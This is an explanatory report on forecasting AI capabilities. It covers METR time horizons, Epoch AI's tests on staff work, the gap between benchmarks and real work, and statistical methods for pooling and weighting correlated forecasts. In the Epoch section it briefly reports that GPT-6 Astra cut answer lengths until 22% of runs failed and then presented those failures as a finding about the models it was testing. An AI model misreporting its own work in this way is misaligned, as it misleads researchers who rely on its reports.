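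A model with a 27-hour horizon may still fail too often to be trusted with a day's work. If β is 0.6, its 80% horizon would be 5.4 hours and its 99% horizon eight minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A planner with a particular job in mind would learn more from a few trial runs of that job than from the average across tasks.

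The human times are another weak point. METR (2026) had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January set, and estimated the rest. The people it timed were also new to the work, so an employee who knew the code would probably be faster. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The eight-minute figure above is also unreliable, because it falls in the range where the straight line fits worst.

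Estimates become very noisy when a model can do nearly every task in the set. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In March, after seeing the Opus result, she decided that her software forecasts were much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of 27 hours suggests that her original forecast may have been about right, though METR had changed the tasks in between.

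METR's November tests also included work that a computer can't grade, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

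The research group Epoch AI gives models jobs that its own employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff, rather than an automatic grader, score the results against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the job over to the model.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but all of the work would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

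*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, held in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two of Anthropic's models matched the standard of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the index would not have helped an employer choose between them. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

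This test also has a selection effect, which makes the models look worse. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task that models master, "no model passed any task" will remain true as long as Epoch has other work that models can't do. The average score and the list of removed tasks are better measures of progress than the number of passes.

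### Why a steady trend can have a loose link to useful work

METR's trend has held up against much criticism. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. For example, if every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves, but the time between doublings stays the same. The trend could still be distorted if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

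A smooth line is therefore good evidence that something is improving at a regular pace, but not that a 27-hour horizon on the test means a 27-hour horizon in an office. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the study's main result, that agents complete 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours on real research work, about a tenth of METR's best figure, although the models differ.

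Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. For the same models, horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam estimated the METR horizons from an index of other benchmarks, which adds error. Some of the delegated tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. If one in ten was impossible, a model would have to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. This could cut the measured horizon to about a third, but most of the gap would remain unexplained. There are no comparable figures for Anthropic, which redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment.

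The forecast depends most on whether the gap is constant. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold gap is only a one-year delay, and a 33-fold gap is a delay of 18 months. If the gap is constant, a planner could add that delay to the benchmark's date. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. That would mean the delay is getting longer and adding a fixed number of months would give a date that is too early, though four months of data from one company aren't enough to be sure.

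The gap arises because developers and test designers both favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises a task and learns from a score, and this works best on such tasks. As training improves, test scores rise, while performance on work that needs a person's judgement can lag behind.

A model can also become useful late and then suddenly for a mathematical reason. Suppose a client accepts a job only if it meets ten requirements, and the model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others.

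| Average share of requirements met | Jobs that meet all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 93% | 48% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster, so more jobs would pass than this at the lower scores. But the pattern fits results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. A project counts only if human judges think the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the test's release met this standard on 2.5% of projects, and Fable 5 met it on 15.8%. Better models and better supporting software both contributed to the increase. Extending the early scores in a straight line would have led a forecaster to expect slow growth.

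### A checklist for demonstrations and scores

A forecaster can turn a demonstration or a score into a likelihood ratio by answering four questions. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers again are for a system that succeeds 90% of the time compared with one that succeeds 20% of the time.

- Who chose the task? If an outsider picks it at random, a system that can do 80% of the tasks in a field is four times as likely to pass as one that can do 20%. If the maker picks it, both will pass, and the ratio is close to 1.
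- How many attempts were there? One announced attempt gives 4.5, and the best of 20 gives 1.01. If the number is unknown and either seems equally likely, the ratio is 0.95/0.59, or 1.6. For a benchmark, the attempts include any other tests and settings that the company tried and didn't publish.
- What help did the system have? Help can be a mapped route, a person off camera, a special adapter or leaked answers. A 30% chance of hidden help that guarantees success cuts the ratio for a single attempt from 4.5 to 2.1.
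- What failure rate does the use require? If the job needs 99% reliability and the worry is that the system has only 90%, one success gives a ratio of just 1.1. Twenty successes in a row give 6.7.

Suppose a planner wants an AI to process invoices unattended and can accept one mistake in 100. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is that good and an 80% chance that it makes one mistake in ten. The maker's video doesn't change her forecast. She then tests the system on 20 of her own old invoices, chosen at random. It gets them all right, so she raises her forecast to 63%. If it had made one mistake, she would have lowered her forecast to 13%, because the worse system has a 27% chance of making exactly one mistake in 20 and the better system has only a 17% chance.

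## Formulas for pooling probabilities

Suppose a planner has three forecasts of whether an AI agent will be able to run a company's payroll unsupervised by the end of 2028. A benchmark trend gives 90%, a market price gives 50%, and a panel of experts gives 20%. She has matched the definitions and deadlines, corrected each figure for known bias, and now needs to combine them into one number. Averaging the probabilities gives 53%, and averaging the log odds gives 57%.

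The choice of rule makes little difference here, but it can matter a lot when a source's probability is close to 0 or 1. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on combining expert forecasts and found no consensus on the best method. The planner therefore has to choose a rule by its properties.

### Averages, medians and trimmed means

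The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, the example gives

(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.533

The logarithmic pool is a weighted average of log odds, turned back into a probability. The log odds of the three forecasts are 2.20, 0 and −1.39, so

(2.20 + 0 − 1.39) / 3 = 0.27, a probability of 0.567

Some authors describe this second rule as a geometric mean, and *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out that the two descriptions are equivalent. The geometric mean of the three "yes" probabilities is 0.448, and that of the three "no" probabilities is 0.342. These add up to 0.790 rather than 1, so we divide by the total, and 0.448/0.790 is again 0.567.

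The median is the middle forecast, 50%. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, which with three sources also gives 50%. Neither would change if the benchmark trend gave 51% or 99.9% instead of 90%. Ignoring the size of an outlier is useful if the outlier is a typing error, but it wastes information if the outlier comes from the best-informed source.

When sources disagree, the linear pool always has a better Brier score than their average score, however good or bad the sources are. If the ability arrives, the three sources have an average Brier score of 0.300 and the linear pool scores 0.218. If it doesn't arrive, the figures are 0.367 and 0.284. The pool is better by 0.082 either way, which is the variance of the three forecasts. Similarly, the logarithmic pool beats the sources' average logarithmic score by 0.236 whether or not the ability arrives.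 A planner who prefers the logarithmic score therefore has some reason to prefer the logarithmic pool. Neither pool is sure to beat the best source, though. If the ability arrives, the benchmark trend's 90% forecast will score better than both pools.

### Sources that are certain or nearly certain

If the expert panel says 0% instead of 20%, the linear pool falls to 47%. The logarithmic pool falls to 0%, because a probability of 0% has log odds of minus infinity. One overconfident source can therefore override all the others. If a second source gives 100%, the logarithmic pool is undefined.

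The usual fix is to replace 0% with a small number, but the result depends heavily on which number. Replacing it with 1% gives a logarithmic pool of 31%, while 0.1% gives 17% and 0.01% gives 9%. The planner could base the number on how often similar sources have been wrong when they called something impossible. If they were wrong about one time in 100, she should use 1%.

The linear pool has the opposite weakness. Suppose one source gives a dangerous ability a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The logarithmic pool is 1% and the linear pool is 5%, and the linear pool would still be 5% if the second estimate were one in a million. The logarithmic pool makes better use of the low figure if it comes from careful study, but the linear pool is safer if it comes from someone who hasn't thought much about the question.

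### Adding news and dividing up the future

Suppose the agent passes a hard trial, and that pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. The planner can update each source's forecast and then pool them, or pool the forecasts first and then update the pooled forecast.

| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 76% | 82% |
| Logarithmic pool | 84% | 84% |

Updating each forecast on new evidence and then pooling them should give the same result as pooling first and then updating, since the evidence is the same. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and the forum post *Aggregating forecasts* cites a finding that only weighted geometric means whose weights add up to 1 have it. The post also argues that the property may not be worth much, because how far a forecaster should update depends on what that forecaster already knows. For example, an expert who had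 watched an agent rehearse a trial should barely change their forecast when the agent passes it.

The linear pool is better for questions with several possible answers because its probabilities still add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. The events could be that an ability arrives before 2030, arrives during the 2030s, or arrives later or never. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The median gives each event 25%, for a total of 75%. The linear pool gives each event one third.

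Dividing by the total makes the other rules' probabilities sum to 100%, but the answer then depends on how the planner splits the future into periods. She would get 32.5% for "before 2030" if she asked only about that deadline, and 33.3% if she asked about all three periods. The difference is small, but the linear pool is easier to keep consistent across a whole curve of dates.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

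*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that any weighted average that gives positive weight to two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and underconfident.

Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one. For example, two testers examine AI systems, half of which can do a certain job. Each runs an independent test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, so each puts the chance that a system can do the job at 80% after a pass and 20% after a fail, and both are perfectly calibrated. When a system passes both tests, the average of their forecasts is 80%. But each pass has a likelihood ratio of 4, so two passes raise the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. This means that 94% of the systems with an average forecast of 80% can do the job, as can 6% of those with an average of 20%.

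The logarithmic pool and the median also give 80% after two passes. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) extends the result to practically every rule whose answer stays between the lowest and highest forecasts. If the forecasters know different things, such a rule almost never uses everything they know.

Probability distributions over dates have the same problem. According to McAndrew and colleagues, Ranjan and Gneiting also proved that a linear pool of calibrated distributions is too spread out. A planner who averages several calibrated forecasts of when an ability will arrive will therefore get too wide a range of dates.

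Random error pulls the average even closer to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, which the psychologist Jonathan Baron and colleagues published in 2014, explains that forecasts near 0% or 100% have more room to err towards the middle than towards the end. Suppose the right answer is 95%, and three forecasters who make errors of similar size on the log-odds scale say 81%, 95% and 99%. Their average is 92%, although the median and the logarithmic pool are both 95%. The paper's other reason applies to the median and the logarithmic pool as well as the average. Each forecaster stays close to 50% to allow for the information they lack, even though the group as a whole has more of that information.

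### Extremising and overlapping information

Extremising corrects this caution by multiplying the pooled log odds by a number greater than 1. In the payroll example, a factor of 1.5 gives

0.27 × 1.5 = 0.41, a probability of 0.60

The same factor moves the linear pool from 53% to 55%. The right factor depends on how much information each source has that the others lack, and it may be impossible to work that out from the forecasts alone.

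Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate the difficulty of pooling probabilities with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it come up heads. Each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. The best combined forecast is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula can give the right answer from them without an assumption about what the forecasters saw.

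Their model makes that assumption explicit. It treats the evidence about an event as a large collection of small pieces, some for and some against, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the evidence, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of what they see in common. The model uses z-scores, which are positions on a normal curve, instead of log odds, but the two scales give similar results. For N forecasters, the best combined forecast multiplies their average z-score by

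γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

Suppose the planner's three sources each see 30% of the evidence. Their average z-score alone gives 56%, and the multiplier changes that as follows:

| Overlap between any two sources | Multiplier | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 88% |
| Half | 1.7 | 60% |
| Four-fifths | 1.2 | 57% |

If the three sources' evidence doesn't overlap, together they cover 90% of all the evidence, which justifies such a confident forecast. As the overlap approaches 100%, the multiplier approaches 1, and the planner should simply average the forecasts.

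### Which way to push

Both the factor of 1.5 and this model push forecasts away from 50%, which makes sense only if everyone would start at 50% without evidence. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that the starting point should be the base rate. Each forecast already includes the base rate, so averaging several forecasts gives it too much weight, and extremising removes the excess.

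One test used more than a million American home loans from 2007, 8.5% of which defaulted. If several models give a loan a 20% chance of default on average, that is well above the overall rate and suggests trouble. If the models' forecasts rest on separate signs of trouble, the combined forecast should be higher than 20%, but pushing it away from 50% would lower it.

To extremise away from a base rate, the planner multiplies only the difference between the pooled log odds and the base rate's log odds:

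new log odds = base + 1.5 × (pooled − base)

If abilities like the payroll agent's have arrived on time in 20% of past cases, the combined forecast rises from 57% to 75%. If this base rate is 70%, the forecast falls to just under 50%, because the sources then imply a lower probability than the base rate. The choice of base rate can matter more than the choice between a linear and a logarithmic pool, and AI forecasters often disagree about which past events to count.

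### Gains in forecasting tournaments

The best-known tests of extremising come from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. They averaged the log odds and multiplied the result by a single factor, which gave more accurate forecasts than several widely used rules. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, they put the best factor between 1.16 and 3.92. In the payroll example, that range gives probabilities from 58% to 74%, so the study supports extremising but leaves the right amount uncertain.

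The overlapping-information paper tested its model on 44 superforecasters and 123 events from the tournament's second year. It estimated the overlap for each event using only that event's forecasts.

| Rule | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.132 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.128 |
| Overlapping-information model | 0.123 |

The model's score is about 7% lower than the linear pool's. Only 23 of the 123 events happened, and a person who knew that in advance and gave every event a 19% chance would have scored 0.152. The linear pool improved on this by 0.020, and the model by a further 0.009. Some of that further gain may be luck, or may have come from pushing low forecasts lower in a year when most events didn't happen.

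Satopää and colleagues also note that the average forecast of a *team* of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising. Team members have already told each other what they know, so each forecast contains most of the group's information.

### When extremising does harm

Sources that repeat the same facts can make even a plain average too extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues give an example that suits AI trials, in which two analysts estimate the chance that a system's next trial will succeed. Both start by considering every success rate equally likely, and each has seen two earlier trials. One analyst saw two successes and estimates 75%, while the other saw one success and one failure and estimates 50%, so their average is 62.5%.

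If the analysts saw four different trials, the full record is three successes and one failure, which gives 67%, so the planner should extremise. If they had one trial in common, it must have been a success, because the first analyst saw only successes. The full record is then two successes and one failure, which gives 60%. This is closer to 50% than the average is, because the average counts the shared success twice.

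Forecasts of AI abilities probably resemble the second case more often than the first. The traders and the experts in the payroll example have almost certainly seen the benchmark trend, and all three sources may have moved after the same model release. A factor close to 1 is a sensible default unless the planner can name important information unique to each source.

Extremising also amplifies any bias the forecasters share, because it multiplies the error along with the evidence. AI won gold at the mathematical olympiad after the superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance. Extremising by a factor of 1.5 would have lowered that forecast to 0.4% and worsened their logarithmic score from 3.8 to 5.6. The planner in this section has already corrected for the biases she knows about, but extremising would still amplify any that nobody has noticed.

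She should also check whether a figure has already been extremised. The Metaculus Prediction included this step, so extremising it again would exaggerate the result.

### Pools of AI forecasters

Researchers can now compare pooling rules on large numbers of forecasts because AI programs can produce many for the same event. The choice of rule seems to matter little when the forecasts come from one system. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on such a system, combined ten forecasts for each question and got Brier scores of 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1142 with the trimmed mean and 0.1138 with the median. All three were substantially better than a single forecast picked at random, and most of the benefit came from the first few forecasts.

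An additional AI agent that investigated why the forecasts disagreed did substantially better than the plain average. The planner could likewise ask why the benchmark trend gives 90% when the experts give 20%. If she learned that the experts had assumed regulators would forbid unsupervised payroll, she could correct their estimate instead of averaging it with the trend's.

Using different AI models doesn't guarantee different information. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between models' errors, so three models provide little more information than one, and there is little reason to extremise their average. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found similar overlap on questions from a Metaculus contest for AI programs. The best pools combined accurate models that made different mistakes. Grok 4 improved pools more than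 its own accuracy would suggest, because its forecasts were less like those of other leading models.

Adding AI forecasts to a market price can even make it worse. *ForecastGym* (2026) compared four language models with a prediction market and with blends of the two:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Mean of the four models | 0.219 |
| Median of the four models | 0.215 |
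| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One-fifth models, four-fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

The Brier score of a blend is a quadratic function of the weight on the models, so three of these figures determine the whole curve. The curve rises from zero weight, so giving the models any weight would have made the market's forecast less accurate on these questions. Earlier work had found that a blend of a model and a human crowd could beat either alone, but the model forecasts in *ForecastGym* apparently added too little information beyond the market price to make up for their larger errors.

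## Weighting sources that are biased and share information

A source's weight should depend on the size of its errors and on how many of them it shares with the other sources. A planner who knew both exactly could calculate the best weights. In practice she has to estimate both from a short record, and using those estimates can make the forecast worse.

### Bias, error and the best weights

Suppose k sources each give a probability for the same event, and the planner converts them to log odds. A simple model of what each source reports is

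yᵢ = x + bᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the log odds that source i reports, and x is the log odds that someone with all the available information would give. The source's bias, bᵢ, is how far it leans up or down on average. The random error, eᵢ, averages zero, and its standard deviation, σᵢ, measures how large the source's random errors usually are. If someone with all the information would say 50%, an unbiased source with σᵢ = 1 will report between 27% and 73% about two-thirds of the time.

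The planner first subtracts the bias. If an executive says 80%, which is log odds of 1.39, and usually overstates the log odds by 1, the corrected log odds are 0.39, or a probability of 60%.

To weight the corrected figures, she needs the covariance matrix of the errors, Σ, a table with one row and one column for each source. Each source's error variance, σᵢ², goes on the diagonal. The entry for sources i and j is ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their errors. With **1** for a column of k ones, the best weights are

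w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

and the combined forecast is

x̂ = w₁(y₁ − b₁) + … + wₖ(yₖ − bₖ)

Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ, ᵀ turns the column of ones into a row, and the division makes the weights add to 1. No other weights that add to 1 give a smaller error variance. Robert Winkler published this result in 1981 for experts estimating an unknown quantity, here x. If the errors are independent, each source's weight is proportional to 1/σᵢ², so a source whose errors are half as large as another's gets four times the weight.

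Assuming a constant bias isn't always realistic. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, multiply x by a bias factor instead of adding a bias to it. An overconfident group with a factor of 1.5 would turn 70% into 78% and 30% into 22%, so subtracting the same amount from x couldn't correct both.

Their model also shows why forecasts alone can't reveal a bias that every source has. Doubling every group's factor and halving the hidden log odds would produce the same forecasts, so Satopää and colleagues had to use the outcomes to set the scale. The additive model has the same problem. If every source leans upward by 1, their reports look like those of unbiased sources forecasting a more likely event.

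### What shared information costs

If k sources have equally large errors and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the best weights are equal. The error variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Independent sources would have σ²/k, so the effective number of sources is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones.

| Correlation | 2 sources | 5 sources | 20 sources | No limit |
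|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of sources is worth less than two independent ones. A planner who already has five such sources would gain more from one that uses different evidence than from 15 more of the same kind.

Correlation between the sources' errors should also make the forecaster less confident. If five sources average 50% and each has a standard error of 1 in log-odds, treating them as independent gives a range of 39% to 61% (one standard deviation either way), but a correlation of 0.6 between their errors widens it to 30% to 70%.

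Even sources that work separately can have errors with a correlation of 0.6 if they share an unknown bias. Suppose each of the five sources has an independent error with a variance of 1, and all five share a bias whose size the planner doesn't know, with a variance of 1.5. The correlation between any two sources' total errors is then 1.5/(1 + 1.5), or 0.6.

### Negative weights

Now take two sources with different error sizes, 1 for source A and 2 for source B, and a correlation of 0.8. The weights are proportional to

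A: σ_B² − ρσ_Aσ_B = 4 − 1.6 = 2.4

B: σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_B = 1 − 1.6 = −0.6

Dividing by the total, 1.8, gives 1.33 for A and −0.33 for B.

If A says 50% and B says 80%, the combined forecast is 39%, which is lower than both. This counterintuitive result follows from the assumptions, under which B tends to make the same mistake as A, but 1.6 times as large. If B is well above A, the most likely explanation is that a shared error has raised both, and B more than A. B's higher forecast therefore suggests that A is too high, so the formula moves the combined forecast away from B, to below A's 50%.

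If the inputs are right, these weights cut the error variance from 1.0, for A alone, to 0.8. But if the true correlation is 0.3, they raise it to 1.7, and the planner would do much better to ignore B.

She is unlikely to know the correlation that well. Even if she could measure both sources' errors exactly on ten past events, her estimate of a true correlation of 0.8 could easily fall anywhere from 0.34 to 0.95. The best weight for B would be 0.09 at a correlation of 0.34 and −0.75 at 0.95. McAndrew and colleagues list correlated experts among the major unsolved problems in combining forecasts.

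A safer rule is to set any negative weight to zero. In this example, that gives up the improvement from 1.0 to 0.8 but avoids the larger possible loss.

### One report behind several forecasts

Events in November 2026 show how quickly sources can become correlated. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The estimate rests mostly on interviews and company data that the public can't see. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so anyone who uses the estimate also relies on METR's choice among them.

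News stories repeated the estimate within hours. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) is a copy of an Associated Press story, so a reader who saw it on two sites had read the same account of a single report twice.

The next day Cotra published an essay subtitled "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She hadn't seen the unredacted report, and she thanked Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project for comments on a draft.

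Four days later Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published their own update. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. By 10 November all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

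Lifland and colleagues say many things changed their minds, but "the single biggest source was the METR report". From it they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

They then used six methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

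| Method | Main input | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in AI's research judgement | Recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up of staff | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in automated research tasks | A graph from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on a benchmark index | Self-reports, or an assumption that the speed-up is under a year old | December or July 2027 |
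| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software alone | 2027 |
| The group's full model | METR's estimate of the AI-driven speed-up | February 2027 |

Six methods agree to within about 18 months, but this is weaker support than it looks because several of them start from the same company's recent progress. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the six together provide as much information as 1.2 independent estimates. The methods differ in how they get from today's speed-up to a future date, so comparing them is a useful check on that step, but it can't reveal an error in the speed-up itself.

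The group's earlier forecasts also depended on METR, because the group's original model relied on METR's time horizons. In August, Lifland and colleagues added one method based on company revenue and another, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. The November update therefore replaced some fairly varied evidence with a new figure from METR, a source the group had already used.

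Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a November story on the news site Nextgov/FCW. The story also appeared on the defence news site Defense One, two weeks after METR's report. It is unclear how much of Sentinel's three-year move rests on METR's findings. The story's summary, "AI is speeding up research, potentially creating a runaway loop", concerns the same development as METR's report, so it would be risky to assume that Sentinel had separate evidence.

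Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and that METR's findings are three times as likely if that forecast is true as if it is false. Those findings should raise the reader's forecast to 50%. If the reader then counts Cotra, the AI Futures Project and Sentinel as three more independent findings of the same strength, the forecast rises to 96%.

Averaging forecasts avoids counting a shared report twice. Suppose two forecasters gave 20% and 40% before the METR report, and both then triple their odds, to 43% and 67%. Averaging their log odds gives 29% before the report and 55% after, which is also a tripling of the odds. But averaging doesn't account for the fact that both forecasts will be wrong together if METR is wrong.

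Averaging also gives too much weight to evidence that several forecasts share. Suppose four forecasts that rely on METR are all 60%, and a fifth, based on unrelated evidence, is 20%. Equal weights give 51%. If the correlation between each pair of the four is 0.9, the formula gives each of them 13% of the weight and the fifth 48%, for a combined forecast of 39%. The planner can get close to this without estimating any correlations by averaging the four first and then averaging the result with the fifth, which gives 38%.

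The later forecasts are still useful because Cotra and the AI Futures Project worked out what METR's estimated speed-up might imply, which most readers couldn't do for themselves. That reasoning deserves credit, but it doesn't confirm METR's measurement.

### Cooke's model of performance weights

The planner may also want to give more weight to sources that have been right before. The best-known method for this is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed around 1990. Risk analysts have used it for nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

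An analyst asks each expert for a 5%, a 50% and a 95% point for typically ten or so quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. If an expert is calibrated, the true values should fall below the 5% point one time in 20 and between the 5% and 50% points nine times in 20, with the same proportions above the 50% point. The expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by luck. The expert's weight is that score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

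The scores fall steeply. In this table, half of an expert's misses are too high and half are too low, and the other true values are split evenly above and below the 50% points.

| True values outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

Luck can therefore have a large effect on the weights. Two equally overconfident experts, whose ranges each miss 30% of the time, could easily miss two and four times in ten questions. If their ranges were equally narrow, the expert with two misses would receive eight times the other's weight.

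Tests of the model have had mixed results. In 2008 Robert Clemen set the weights using some of the questions with known answers, tested them on the rest, and found no clear advantage over equal weights. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger test covering 33 studies. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 studies when tested on the same questions used to set them, and in 26 when set on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest.

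The second figure is good evidence for the method, although one of the testers invented it. The performance-weighted forecasts did better because their ranges were narrower, but they were less well calibrated on new questions than the equally weighted ones. The narrower ranges may not be worth the worse calibration for a planner who worries most about an ability arriving before her range begins.

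Cooke's model is also hard to apply to AI forecasts. It weights sources by their answers to test questions, and although a panel can answer ten questions about next month's benchmark scores, there is no way to get those answers from a share price. The model also scores each expert separately, so five well-calibrated experts who all rely on METR would each get a high weight.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

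Economists have repeatedly found that a simple average of forecasts beats one with carefully estimated weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. McAndrew and colleagues report that more advanced methods have improved only marginally on equal weights.

The usual explanation is that weights learned from few outcomes are noisy. Suppose two sources are equally good and have independent errors. If the planner estimates the size of each source's errors from ten of its past forecasts, her weights will differ by chance, and the combined error variance will be 9% larger on average than with equal weights. If one source's errors are 25% larger than the other's, equal weights make the variance only 5% larger than the best possible weights would. In that case, she would need nearly 20 past forecasts from each source before learned weights did better on average than equal weights.

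Even that assumes she can measure each error exactly. In reality nobody observes x, only whether the event happened, so she would need hundreds of graded events, and no source of AI forecasts has that many. Satopää and colleagues had trouble estimating individual biases because most forecasters in their study gave only one forecast per question, so they used one bias for each group of people with the same self-rated expertise.

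A source's track record can also come from a subject other than AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical events, but Todd found that they underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

A sensible compromise is to start from equal weights and move towards performance weights as outcomes accumulate:

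weight = (1 − α)/k + α × performance weight, where α = n/(n + m)

Here n is the number of comparable outcomes so far, and m is the number at which performance weights should do about as well as equal weights. In the example with 25% larger errors, m would be nearly 20. It should be higher for yes-or-no outcomes, and even m = 40 probably gives the performance weights too much influence.

In the payroll example, the benchmark trend gave 90%, the market 50% and the experts 20%. Suppose their past accuracy suggests weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

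| Outcomes so far | α | Trend | Market | Experts | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 61% |
| 120 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 72% |

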